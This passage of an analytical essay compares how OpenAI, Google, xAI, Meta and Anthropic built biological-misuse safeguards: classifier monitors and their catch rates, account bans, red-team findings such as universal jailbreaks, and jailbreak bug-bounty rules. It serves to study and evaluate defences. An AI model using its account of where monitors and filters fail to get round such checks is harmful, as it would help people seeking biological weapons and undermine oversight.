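The trained model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts written by biologists who were trying to make it fail, up from 77.9% for o4-mini. OpenAI's monitors have to catch the remaining unsafe responses. A fast classifier checks all traffic, including the agent's calls to outside tools, to determine only whether it concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model categorizes it and blocks it if necessary. This keeps costs down because most conversations never reach the slower model.

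The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in a test that resembled ordinary traffic. About a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology, but these errors only waste some computation. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a much harder test, and about a third of its flags were mistakes. OpenAI accepted these mistakes because it would rather block some safe answers than let dangerous ones through.

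OpenAI had used a simpler version of this system since it launched o3 and o4-mini, whose system card it published on 16 April (OpenAI 2025). That version also used a reasoning model to check for biological and chemical threats. According to Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*, it blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests. OpenAI filled the July test with borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version, so the lower figure of 83.8% does not mean that the monitor got worse.

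OpenAI can also ban users for blocked or suspicious conversations. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, look for people trying to make a weapon, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under another name. In extreme cases it may contact the police. To test the process, OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through it, and its staff banned the accounts of everyone who had been active.

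Outside testers found weaknesses before launch. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. The 16 specialists who tried to break the protections made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or reviewed them and judged the content acceptable.

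OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent helped novices when its safeguards were on. People without biosafety training took quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents, using either ordinary search tools alone or those tools and ChatGPT Agent. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. The study could rule out only a large effect. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests. OpenAI did not publish how much computing its monitors used or how often ordinary ChatGPT Agent users were wrongly blocked, so it is hard to compare these burdens with those of Anthropic's safeguards.

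### Google's interventions

Google disclosed much less about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It said that "model-level and system-level interventions" prevent dangerous answers, and that rate limits make it harder to extract a lot of information. It did not say whether the system-level part is a classifier or how it works. Google monitors use after the fact, and human reviewers, some of them CBRN specialists, can have an abusive account disabled. Its red teams test the protections against universal jailbreaks and attacks on single questions.

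Google did not publish how often these safeguards block requests or estimate how much they reduce the model's usefulness. The nearest figure comes from a general safety test, in which Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe. Google attributed this kind of loss to refusals of harmless requests. But the test covers all of Google's content rules, so it does not show how much of the loss, if any, came from biological safeguards.

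Google describes its safeguards as "model-level and system-level interventions," a phrase that could fit almost any sensible design. The wording would look much the same whether Google had borrowed a great deal from Anthropic or nothing at all.

### Which features look borrowed

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Would an independent designer choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Before 2025 | Before 2025 | By August 2025 | Almost certainly |
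| Blocking dangerous answers live | Research in January 2025, in use from 22 May | o3 monitor in April 2025, two-stage version in July | August 2025, method not given | Almost certainly |
| Reviewing use afterwards | Planned October 2024, in use May 2025 | Human monitoring from April 2025 | August 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Acting against abusive users | Before May 2025 | By June 2025 | August 2025 | Almost certainly |
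| Securing the weights | Over 100 new controls by May 2025 | Layered controls, described June 2025 | RAND's SL2, already met by August 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Looser access for vetted users | Planned October 2024, in use May 2025 | Planned June 2025, still in development in July | None described | Probably |
| A cheap filter before an expensive one | January 2026 | July 2025 | None described for live blocking | Probably |
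| Limits on outbound data | Bandwidth limits, May 2025 | "Egress controls", June 2025 | None described | Yes for general controls, perhaps not for bandwidth limits |
| Filters trained on examples generated from a written constitution | January 2025 | None described | None described | Perhaps not |
| Prizes for one jailbreak that beats a whole series of questions | February 2025 | July 2025 | None described | Perhaps not |

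The first five features provide almost no evidence about copying, but the constitution provides more. It was the most distinctive part of Anthropic's system, and a competitor could have followed the published method. OpenAI instead had a reasoning model compare each answer with a taxonomy, much as it had begun to do with o3. OpenAI did use machine-generated labels to test its fast classifier, but that is a common practice. If OpenAI had been working from Anthropic's design, its system would probably use more of that central method.

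The two companies' approaches to vetted access are more similar. Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers in May, and in June OpenAI said it was developing ways to give vetted institutions more capable help. But vaccine researchers and biodefence laboratories would have asked for such access anyway, and the schemes differ. Anthropic lifts certain blocks for a customer and can restore them if it suspects misuse, whereas OpenAI planned to give trusted customers detailed answers on dual-use biology while still refusing weaponization requests.

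Anthropic and OpenAI also both sort content into three groups, with a dual-use category in the middle. Anthropic described its groups on 22 May and OpenAI described its own in July, so OpenAI could have borrowed the idea. But biologists have long worried about dual-use research, and any company that wanted to block weapons work without blocking medicine would need a middle category. OpenAI also set broader limits. Anthropic said its classifiers block a "narrow range" of information, while OpenAI withheld detailed help across high-risk dual-use biology. If OpenAI had only wanted to match Anthropic, it could have copied the narrower rule and inconvenienced fewer customers.

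The most important resemblance is probably a shared assumption about attackers. Anthropic assumed that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would give an attacker reliable help for that long, and worried less about single harmful answers. In July OpenAI assumed much the same about the time needed, and said that preventing universal jailbreaks had been its "core area of focus". In August Google also wrote that making a weapon would require many interactions over an extended period.

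Other assumptions would also have been reasonable. Anthropic admitted that a novice might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without the model, so it is somewhat surprising that all three companies built their defences around long campaigns. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had both consulted SecureBio about how an attacker might use a model, and shared advice would explain why their defences matched without any copying. OpenAI added its own concern that the model might help people who were already experts, and said it had put protections against this in place before launch.

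OpenAI's wording changed during the summer. In its post of 18 June, OpenAI described red teams trying to get past all of its defences but did not use the term "universal jailbreak", which it used repeatedly a month later. The change could reflect Anthropic's May reports. It could also reflect the difference between a short public post and a technical document, or the work of the UK AI Security Institute, which had been finding universal attacks on OpenAI's system.

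### The bug bounties

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are the most likely case of direct borrowing. Software companies have used them for years, but they were new for AI safety flaws when Anthropic began testing a programme in August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found such flaws in chatbots. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including CBRN.

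Three contests in 2025 are worth comparing. Anthropic's February contest concerned chemical weapons, but its format is relevant to the biological ones that followed.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with research classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers, then Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent |
| Task | Get answers to eight questions | Find a universal jailbreak for CBRN topics | Get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt |
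| Top prize | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear every level | Up to $25,000 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear every level |
| Lesser prizes | $10,000 for the first person to clear every level | Less for weaker or narrower jailbreaks | $10,000 for the first team to clear every level with several prompts, and possibly smaller awards |
| Who could enter | Anyone | Invited researchers, with open applications | Invited researchers, with open applications |

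Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) gives the terms for May, and OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) gives those for July. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a slightly different payment range of $1,500 to $26,000. A skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top payment would make $520 an hour.

The equal top prizes of $25,000 are the most obvious match, but they are weak evidence because $25,000 is a round number. The structure of the prizes is stronger evidence, since a company could instead pay for each dangerous answer, pay by severity, or hire testers by the hour. OpenAI set a series of questions and offered its main prize for a single method that worked on all of them, with $10,000 for a team that needed several methods. Anthropic had offered almost the same combination in February. OpenAI's ten questions also match the number in Anthropic's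 prototype test, although ten is a natural choice.

The similarities could have arisen without copying. A company that considers universal jailbreaks the main danger has good reason to pay most for them, and a smaller prize keeps people trying when the main one looks out of reach. OpenAI also required all participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and did not adopt Anthropic's sliding scale. Still, companies working independently would probably not often choose this particular set of rules, and OpenAI's staff could easily have read Anthropic's.

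If OpenAI borrowed the format, it most likely took it from the February contest, which took place 15 weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The May bounty is closer in date but less similar. Borrowing contest rules also would not show that OpenAI needed Anthropic's example to protect ChatGPT Agent. The monitors and account bans provide most of the protection, while the bounty tests the safeguards after launch and helps OpenAI repair them.

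OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which opened on 25 August, kept the same prizes and number of questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five in April 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic had already replaced its short May contest with a new programme for Opus 4 on the day it released the model, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the effort as ongoing. OpenAI may have followed that example too, but a company that keeps releasing new models has an obvious reason to keep testing them.

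### Published research and the activation

Anthropic had published its planned layers of safeguards and its classifier method well before it activated ASL-3 on 22 May, so a competitor that learned from those publications was not reacting to the activation.

Anthropic released some new information with the activation: test results for the production version, more detail about vetting and monitoring, and its limits on outbound data. Only the limits provide possible evidence of influence. On 18 June, less than four weeks after the activation, OpenAI listed "egress controls" among the ways it protects its weights. This is weak evidence because "egress controls" is a standard network security term for restrictions on outgoing traffic, and OpenAI did not mention bandwidth, the unusual feature of Anthropic's limits.

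The activation may have mattered more as proof that such protections were practical, and that influence would not show in the design of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could have kept its own monitors and changed only how readily it used them. The design evidence therefore counts against OpenAI having copied ASL-3, but it is of little help in judging whether ASL-3 affected OpenAI's decision to launch under the High designation.

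Anthropic's later work shows how easy it is to mistake a common solution for a borrowed one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which presents the improved system Anthropic published in January 2026, credits team members with work on "two-stage classifiers". OpenAI had described its own two-stage monitor six months earlier. The reasoning that suggests OpenAI borrowed its bounty would also suggest that Anthropic took this idea from OpenAI. More likely, both companies noticed that running a compute-heavy check on every message is wasteful.

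### Whether anyone used Anthropic's report

Anthropic hoped its ASL-3 report would help others build similar protections, and a citation would be the simplest sign that a competitor had used it. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent lists six references, none of them to the ASL-3 report or Anthropic's classifier paper. Google's Deep Think card doesn't cite either document.

These absences are weak evidence, because OpenAI's document describes two classifiers but cites no classifier research by Anthropic or anyone else. Five of its six references are to benchmarks, and the other is to OpenAI's own earlier work on biological threats.

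The people who tested the safeguards could also have carried knowledge of them between companies. In February 2025, Anthropic thanked the UK AI Security Institute, under its former name, for attacking prototypes of its classifiers, and the institute later attacked OpenAI's system. Cunningham and colleagues also thank FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which tested safeguards for OpenAI, although their work for Anthropic may have come later. A tester who has spent weeks on one company's safeguards knows where to look for weaknesses in another's, and can help to strengthen them without revealing anything confidential.

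OpenAI gave the UK institute unusual access, including to its policy text and the private reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI said the institute's attacks helped it improve its safeguards efficiently. The institute may have gained some of its skill by practising on Anthropic's classifiers. If so, OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's early start, but through a government tester and probably before ASL-3 was active.

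## Evidence from other developers and from cyber risk

Other developers also saw Anthropic activate ASL-3, and their responses are a rough check on how much its example mattered. The capability explanation predicts that companies with equally strong models strengthened their safeguards, while the influence explanation predicts that Anthropic's close competitors did.

The check is rough because companies that release their models' weights cannot protect those models with live classifiers, so they could not have followed Anthropic.

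### xAI

xAI is the most useful comparison because its Grok 4 model was similar in biological ability to its competitors' models, and the company showed little interest in their safety practices. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, almost seven weeks after Claude Opus 4, and published no system card with it. In SecureBio's tests, Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on text-only virology questions.

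Employees of rival developers publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether xAI's test results "would seem to necessitate additional safeguards". Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, and in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* he names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as developers that customarily publish such reports. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

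The influence explanation depends on this kind of pressure, in which staff at leading companies press a competitor to do what the others do. But Marks and Barak mainly wanted a published report, and developers had promised such reports long before ASL-3.

*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an outside tester, reported in a 15 July update that xAI now seemed to have simple keyword filters for chemical, biological and self-harm queries, which did not stop any of the methods in the post. The update came 54 days after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. The filters may have been a reaction to the tester's post or to other bad news that week, since xAI had just apologised for antisemitic posts by an earlier version of Grok.

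xAI finally published its documents on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports scores with safeguards removed:

| Test | Grok 4, developer version | Grok 4, web version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

SecureBio scored Grok 4 at 45.8% on the text-only virology questions, well below either of xAI's figures, so SecureBio and xAI probably tested it differently. All of these scores are higher than the experts'. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and, consistent with the capability explanation, gave the model's "strong dual-use biological capabilities" as the reason for its filters.

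xAI (2025) issued its risk framework the same day. It named five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to laboratory methods, that its models should not substantially help with. xAI worked these out with SecureBio, RAND and two other organisations. It would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

Under this rule, xAI counted individual answers, whereas Anthropic worried most about a single jailbreak that would work reliably across dozens of questions. A system just inside xAI's limit would give an attacker who tried 20 unrelated queries about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). xAI does not seem to have based its rule on Anthropic's published reasoning.

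Most of xAI's plan also predated Anthropic's ASL-3 activation. In a draft published three months earlier, in February 2025, xAI (2025) had already listed filters on questions and answers about weapons of mass destruction, exceptions for vetted users, and possible bounties, and had chosen the same virology test. The draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. The company promised an update within three months but took six, so the framework's publication date gives no sign that ASL-3 created urgency at xAI.

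The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that within about three months, four companies went from denying that their models had dangerous biological capabilities to acknowledging that they might. It rates the published evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse safeguards as decent but calls xAI's claims dubious. For example, Grok did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, although xAI may have kept its filters narrow on purpose. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues more broadly that the framework does very little to reduce risk.

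xAI therefore fits the capability explanation fairly well on *whether* a company acts, and poorly on *how*. It had a strong model and added biological filters, but it did the work later and explained it less. Influence remains possible, since xAI competes with Anthropic as well. But a company that would not follow its rivals in publishing a safety report probably did not need their example to filter questions about weapons.

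xAI's later documents show how much a model's classification depends on judgement. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from 2026, reports a virology score of 65.5%, about three times the expert average, and describes the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". The card's biology section gives no number for the threshold. The score isn't comparable with Grok 4's because it includes questions with images. Another company might have announced a precautionary designation after a similar result. xAI still reported that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries with all its safeguards on.

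### Meta

Meta released Llama 4 with downloadable weights in April 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as part of its own Meta AI service. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes chemical and biological risk as elevated before mitigations and acceptable after them. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a more powerful version, Meta explained that tests of both models without safeguards "could not rule out" high risk in the same area.

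Anthropic used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4, and Google used it for Deep Think. Meta may have learned it from them, but Meta had also just rewritten its own rules. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" than the previous one and added a commitment to publish safety reports.

Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Spark can't separate the explanations, because too much changed between the two releases. Meta had a stronger model and could now control how people used it, and four competitors had already adopted biological safeguards. Any one of these changes could have been enough. The delay of more than ten months after ASL-3 is only weak evidence against influence, because Meta had no new flagship to launch in between.

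Meta's change in how it released the model probably influenced the design of its safeguards the most. Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals to pretraining data filtering, safety training, and "system-level guardrails". Data filtering would also help protect a downloadable model, but system-level guardrails are reliable only if Meta runs the system itself. OpenAI faced the same constraint with gpt-oss.

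### Chinese open-weight developers

The leading Chinese developers have published much less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with published policies for severe risks as of December 2025, none of them from mainland China. The list includes smaller firms such as Magic, Cohere and the Korean company Naver, so a company doesn't need one of the world's strongest models to write such a policy.

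In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The institute added that its index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies had less need to write their own rules because China already regulated advanced AI. Barak acknowledged that DeepSeek publishes some safety information but said its R1 model was easy to jailbreak.

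Chinese developers may test for biological risk without publishing the results, so their lack of published policies does not show that they ignore the problem. Without such policies, however, outsiders cannot check whether ASL-3 affected these developers. The public record contains nothing from them comparable to OpenAI's High designation or Google's alert.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capability explanation, in which a company adds safeguards once its model becomes strong enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI and biology, found that the gap between the leading national AI programmes had narrowed by spring 2026. If capability alone produced public designations, they should have begun to appear in China too. A company also seems to need at least a prior commitment that specifies what to do and a product it can control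 after release. OpenAI and Google had both by 22 May 2025.

The influence explanation doesn't account for this evidence any better. DeepSeek and Zhipu could read Anthropic's announcement as easily as OpenAI could. A reasonable reply is that they don't compete with Anthropic for the same customers or face scrutiny from the same journalists, but that would mean Anthropic's example influences only companies already under similar pressure.

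### Cyber risk

Cyber risk, the danger that a model will help someone break into computer systems, can show what other companies do when Anthropic has not acted first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic's old policy did not treat cyber operations as a formal category and only kept them under "active assessment". The policy therefore had no cyber threshold for other companies to copy.

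| Company | Biological step | Cyber step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025 | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT Agent as High, July 2025 | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February 2026 |
| Google | Reported an alert for Deep Think, August 2025 | Reported an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by August 2025 |
| xAI | Filtered questions to Grok 4, July 2025 | Relied on basic refusals for Grok 4, August 2025 |
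| Meta | Could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark, April 2026 | Could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |

Google's cyber alert came before its biological one. In the Deep Think card, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "originally reached" the cyber alert threshold, and that the company had since deployed mitigations and was testing more often. The card does not give the date of that first alert, which could have been before or after 22 May. Either way, Google had used its procedure of test, alert and response for cyber risk, where Anthropic had no equivalent.

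However, Google faced less doubt in cyber than in biology. Deep Think solved all 13 medium challenges in Google's main test of hacking without human help, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones, and Google could say that the model had not reached either cyber CCL. In biology, Google had to decide what to do without knowing whether the model had reached a CCL. The cyber alert shows that Google responds when a model reaches a set score, but it is weaker evidence of how Google would have resolved an ambiguous result in biology without a competitor's example.

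OpenAI's designation of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, is closer to what happened in biology. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had used that level for cyber. No competitor's cyber designation explains this decision as well as Anthropic's ASL-3 activation might explain OpenAI's High designation of ChatGPT Agent in biology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a High level for cyber, and the company applied it because the model might have reached that level.

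Even the cyber case does not quite show that OpenAI's framework leads to such decisions without another developer's example. By February 2026 OpenAI had already made two precautionary designations in biology. If Anthropic had influenced the one for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI may have been applying to cyber risk a practice it had adopted from Anthropic. The case shows only that OpenAI did not need a new example for each kind of risk.

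According to NTI, OpenAI briefly withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, before Anthropic existed. OpenAI therefore did not have to learn the idea of holding back a model on suspicion of danger from a competitor six years later.

The cyber dates also show why timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI followed Anthropic on biology. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent 56 days after Anthropic activated ASL-3. In cyber, Anthropic acted second, announcing on 8 April 2026 that it would give Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, 62 days after OpenAI's designation. That similar gap is little reason to think Anthropic followed OpenAI, because Anthropic had an obvious reason of its own to restrict access. According to NTI, Mythos Preview had reached the top of existing tests for finding security flaws and could discover unknown ones in real software.

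No formal cyber threshold required Anthropic to take that step, so a sufficiently alarming test result can prompt precaution even without a framework.

xAI's treatment of the two risks is harder to interpret. In its August 2025 documents, it added special filters for biology, where Grok 4 beat experts, and relied on ordinary refusals for cyber, where outside testers had found the model weaker than a human professional. This is what one would expect from a company guided by its own test results. But Anthropic had set an example in biology and none in cyber, so a company that followed Anthropic would have made the same choice.

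Meta's later decision does not have that problem. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology or in cyber, and it applied the same rule to both. Like OpenAI, Meta seems to have a general way of handling uncertainty that no longer depends on which company acted first in a particular field.

### What happened when Anthropic loosened its policy

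If competitors become stricter because Anthropic does, they might also relax when it does. Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 allows a test of this. Anthropic dropped its implied pledge to pause development when it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

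Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They wrote that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but did not say which. They were less troubled by the loss of the pledge, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and the old policy already had an escape clause.

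For biology, the test is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic kept its biological safeguards and promised at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A company that imitated Anthropic exactly would therefore have kept its classifiers and weakened its promises about future models.

Google mostly tightened its framework in its next revision, on 17 April. It kept its existing CBRN level and added a lower one for models that could help cause "significant but not severe" harm. It also raised the security it recommends for dangerous models, adding protections against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, calls the update a meaningful improvement but criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm and for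 still relying mostly on its own judgement.

Google published this revision 52 days after Anthropic's, a shorter gap than the 71 days between the ASL-3 activation and the release of Deep Think. Yet Anthropic's loosening is very unlikely to have caused Google's tightening. Google was more likely working to its own timetable, as it may have been in August 2025.

Google had been reading Anthropic's policy. In a footnote on the wider discussion that informed its framework, Google links to Anthropic's page of policy updates, OpenAI's framework, and guidance from industry and government. Under the framework, as in 2025, Google also considers what competitors have released. If a similarly capable model is already public and has few protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger.

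xAI and Meta did not remove their biological safeguards either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated six weeks after Anthropic's revision, reports that an input filter still refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The company was considering real-time monitoring as well. Meta brought in its stricter framework with Muse Spark at about the same time.

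OpenAI's releases that spring also suggest that it had not relaxed its biological safeguards. NTI reports that in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic placed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at equivalent levels of biological risk. OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, only to customers in its trusted access programme. SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would resist attempts to get around them, but this doubt about their quality is not evidence that OpenAI had relaxed them. These releases do not show whether OpenAI softened its written promises about future models, which is where GovAI's analysts expected problems.

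Industry-wide evidence gives their fear some support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic still came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. But such a report would count Anthropic's own revision among the changes, and companies under the same commercial pressure could all retreat without copying one another. Blaming Anthropic's example would require evidence that a particular company dropped a particular promise after February and had been prepared to keep it before.

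The lack of any visible retreat on biological safeguards is only slight evidence that Anthropic's example did not matter in 2025. Companies have their own reasons to keep filters they have already built, so a competitor's example could easily have helped start a practice that later continued without it.

Competitors could also influence Anthropic. Under the new policy, which it adopted nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. This is the clearest commitment in any of the companies' rules to strengthen safeguards to match a rival's.

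## Evidence of shared outside pressures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the same industry body, consult some of the same biologists and have made some of the same public promises. Any of these ties could have led all three to act in the summer of 2025 without one company following another. All three had already set their thresholds by then, so a shared pressure helps explain what they did that summer only if it came at about the right time and gave them a reason to act on unclear test results.

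The table lists the main candidates and how many days before or after Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 each one came.

| Date | Event | Days from 22 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | 366 before |
| 18 March 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum publishes advice on who should see the results of biological tests | 65 before |
| 28 March 2025 | The Forum announces that its members will share information about risks | 55 before |
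| 12 May 2025 | The Forum describes a common biological threshold | 10 before |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice | 49 after |
| 30 July 2025 | The Forum publishes a paper on biological safeguards | 69 after |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 72 after |

### The Forum's common threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum concluded that all six were slight variations on "non-expert uplift", the idea that a model becomes a concern when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

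The paper came too late to cause this agreement, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published their definitions by April. But the Forum based the paper on discussions among its members and with experts from universities, industry and government. Similar discussions earlier could have brought the definitions closer together.

The Forum's summary is closer to Anthropic's definition than to any other member's. Both refer to "individuals or groups" and to obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon. Amazon uses "produce and deploy", Microsoft uses "develop and deliver", and OpenAI uses only "create". The Forum may have picked the broadest wording available. Still, a shared source can pass on one company's ideas, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's influence. That influence would have come from Anthropic's written policy, which had used the definition since October 2024, and not from the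 ASL-3 activation.

The Forum gave its members some support for acting early but did not require it. It advised them to combine several kinds of evidence, because one test was unlikely to establish whether a model had crossed the threshold. It admitted that nobody knew which combination was enough. It also warned that information alone might not help an attacker much without a laboratory and dangerous materials. For that reason, it wanted companies to use the threshold mainly to decide whether to study a model further or add safeguards. A company with results like those for Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent could have followed this advice by doing either.

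The Frontier Model Forum published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) after Anthropic and OpenAI already had their safeguards in use, and two days before Google released Deep Think, so it can't have been a template for Anthropic or OpenAI. The discussions behind the paper must have started earlier, though. One of its themes is that society needs protections outside AI models as well as technical safeguards inside them. OpenAI had made the same argument six weeks earlier, on 18 June. That could reflect shared discussions, although biosecurity specialists had been calling for such protections for years.

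Forum membership did not lead every company to act that summer. Meta's threshold appears in the May paper alongside those of the other companies, but Meta had no new flagship model to release and took no comparable step until April 2026.

### What members could tell each other in private

The Forum's information-sharing agreement matters more than its papers, because it gave Anthropic a way to warn its competitors before it warned the public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of its member companies signed. They agreed to share three kinds of information, on a voluntary basis and only with each other:

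- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", including those related to CBRN weapons

The last of these would cover a finding that a new model had become much better at helping someone acquire a virus, so Anthropic could have told OpenAI and Google about Opus 4's results before 22 May. The Forum had already tried something similar. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum made sure researchers at other companies were notified.

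No public document shows that Anthropic shared its results early. If it did, OpenAI and Google had longer to respond than the dates of the public announcements suggest. The Frontier Model Forum reported in a later update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It did not say which company had shared what, or when.

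The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use biological questions. If that work had begun by the summer of 2025, it could help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI sorted biological requests in similar ways.

The lack of public evidence about these exchanges means little, because the members had planned to keep some of it private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes that companies publish some test results, show others only to trusted experts and keep the rest to themselves, which would make the most alarming results the least likely to become public.

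However, release dates and planned safety levels are not among the three kinds of information the agreement covers. The Forum says its system is designed to comply with antitrust law, and competitors who coordinate their launches can get into legal trouble. It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic would tell OpenAI what its model can now do than that it would share its plan to activate ASL-3 on 22 May and urge OpenAI to do the same in July.

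If Anthropic privately warned other labs by sharing its test results, that would count as influence by Anthropic but not as an effect of ASL-3, because Anthropic could have shared the same results and then released Opus 4 under its old safeguards.

### SecureBio

All three companies used SecureBio's virology questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI also took its advice about attackers. A shared tester can make companies worry at the same time by giving them the same difficult test. But SecureBio's scores don't explain OpenAI's labels, because OpenAI labeled gpt-5-thinking High and kept o3 below High even though their results were similar. If SecureBio influenced the High label, it was probably through its advice rather than its scores.

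Similar wording about the two companies' models hints at shared advice. Outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI reported SecureBio's view that ChatGPT Agent had "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. If some of the same people advised both companies, their judgement may have influenced both decisions. But such wording is common among people who test models, and the two companies' models had improved in different ways.

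SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that the organisation also briefed staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who were working on biological standards. OpenAI was working with both CAISI and SecureBio that year. If both had urged caution, OpenAI should not have treated their advice as fully independent.

Anthropic's ASL-3 activation was public by July, but a tester could still have passed on a sense of what good practice now looked like. A tester who had recently seen one company take strict precautions might well ask the next one why it was doing less. In that case, Anthropic's example would have reached OpenAI through a third party, and OpenAI could truthfully have described it as expert advice.

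### Government testers

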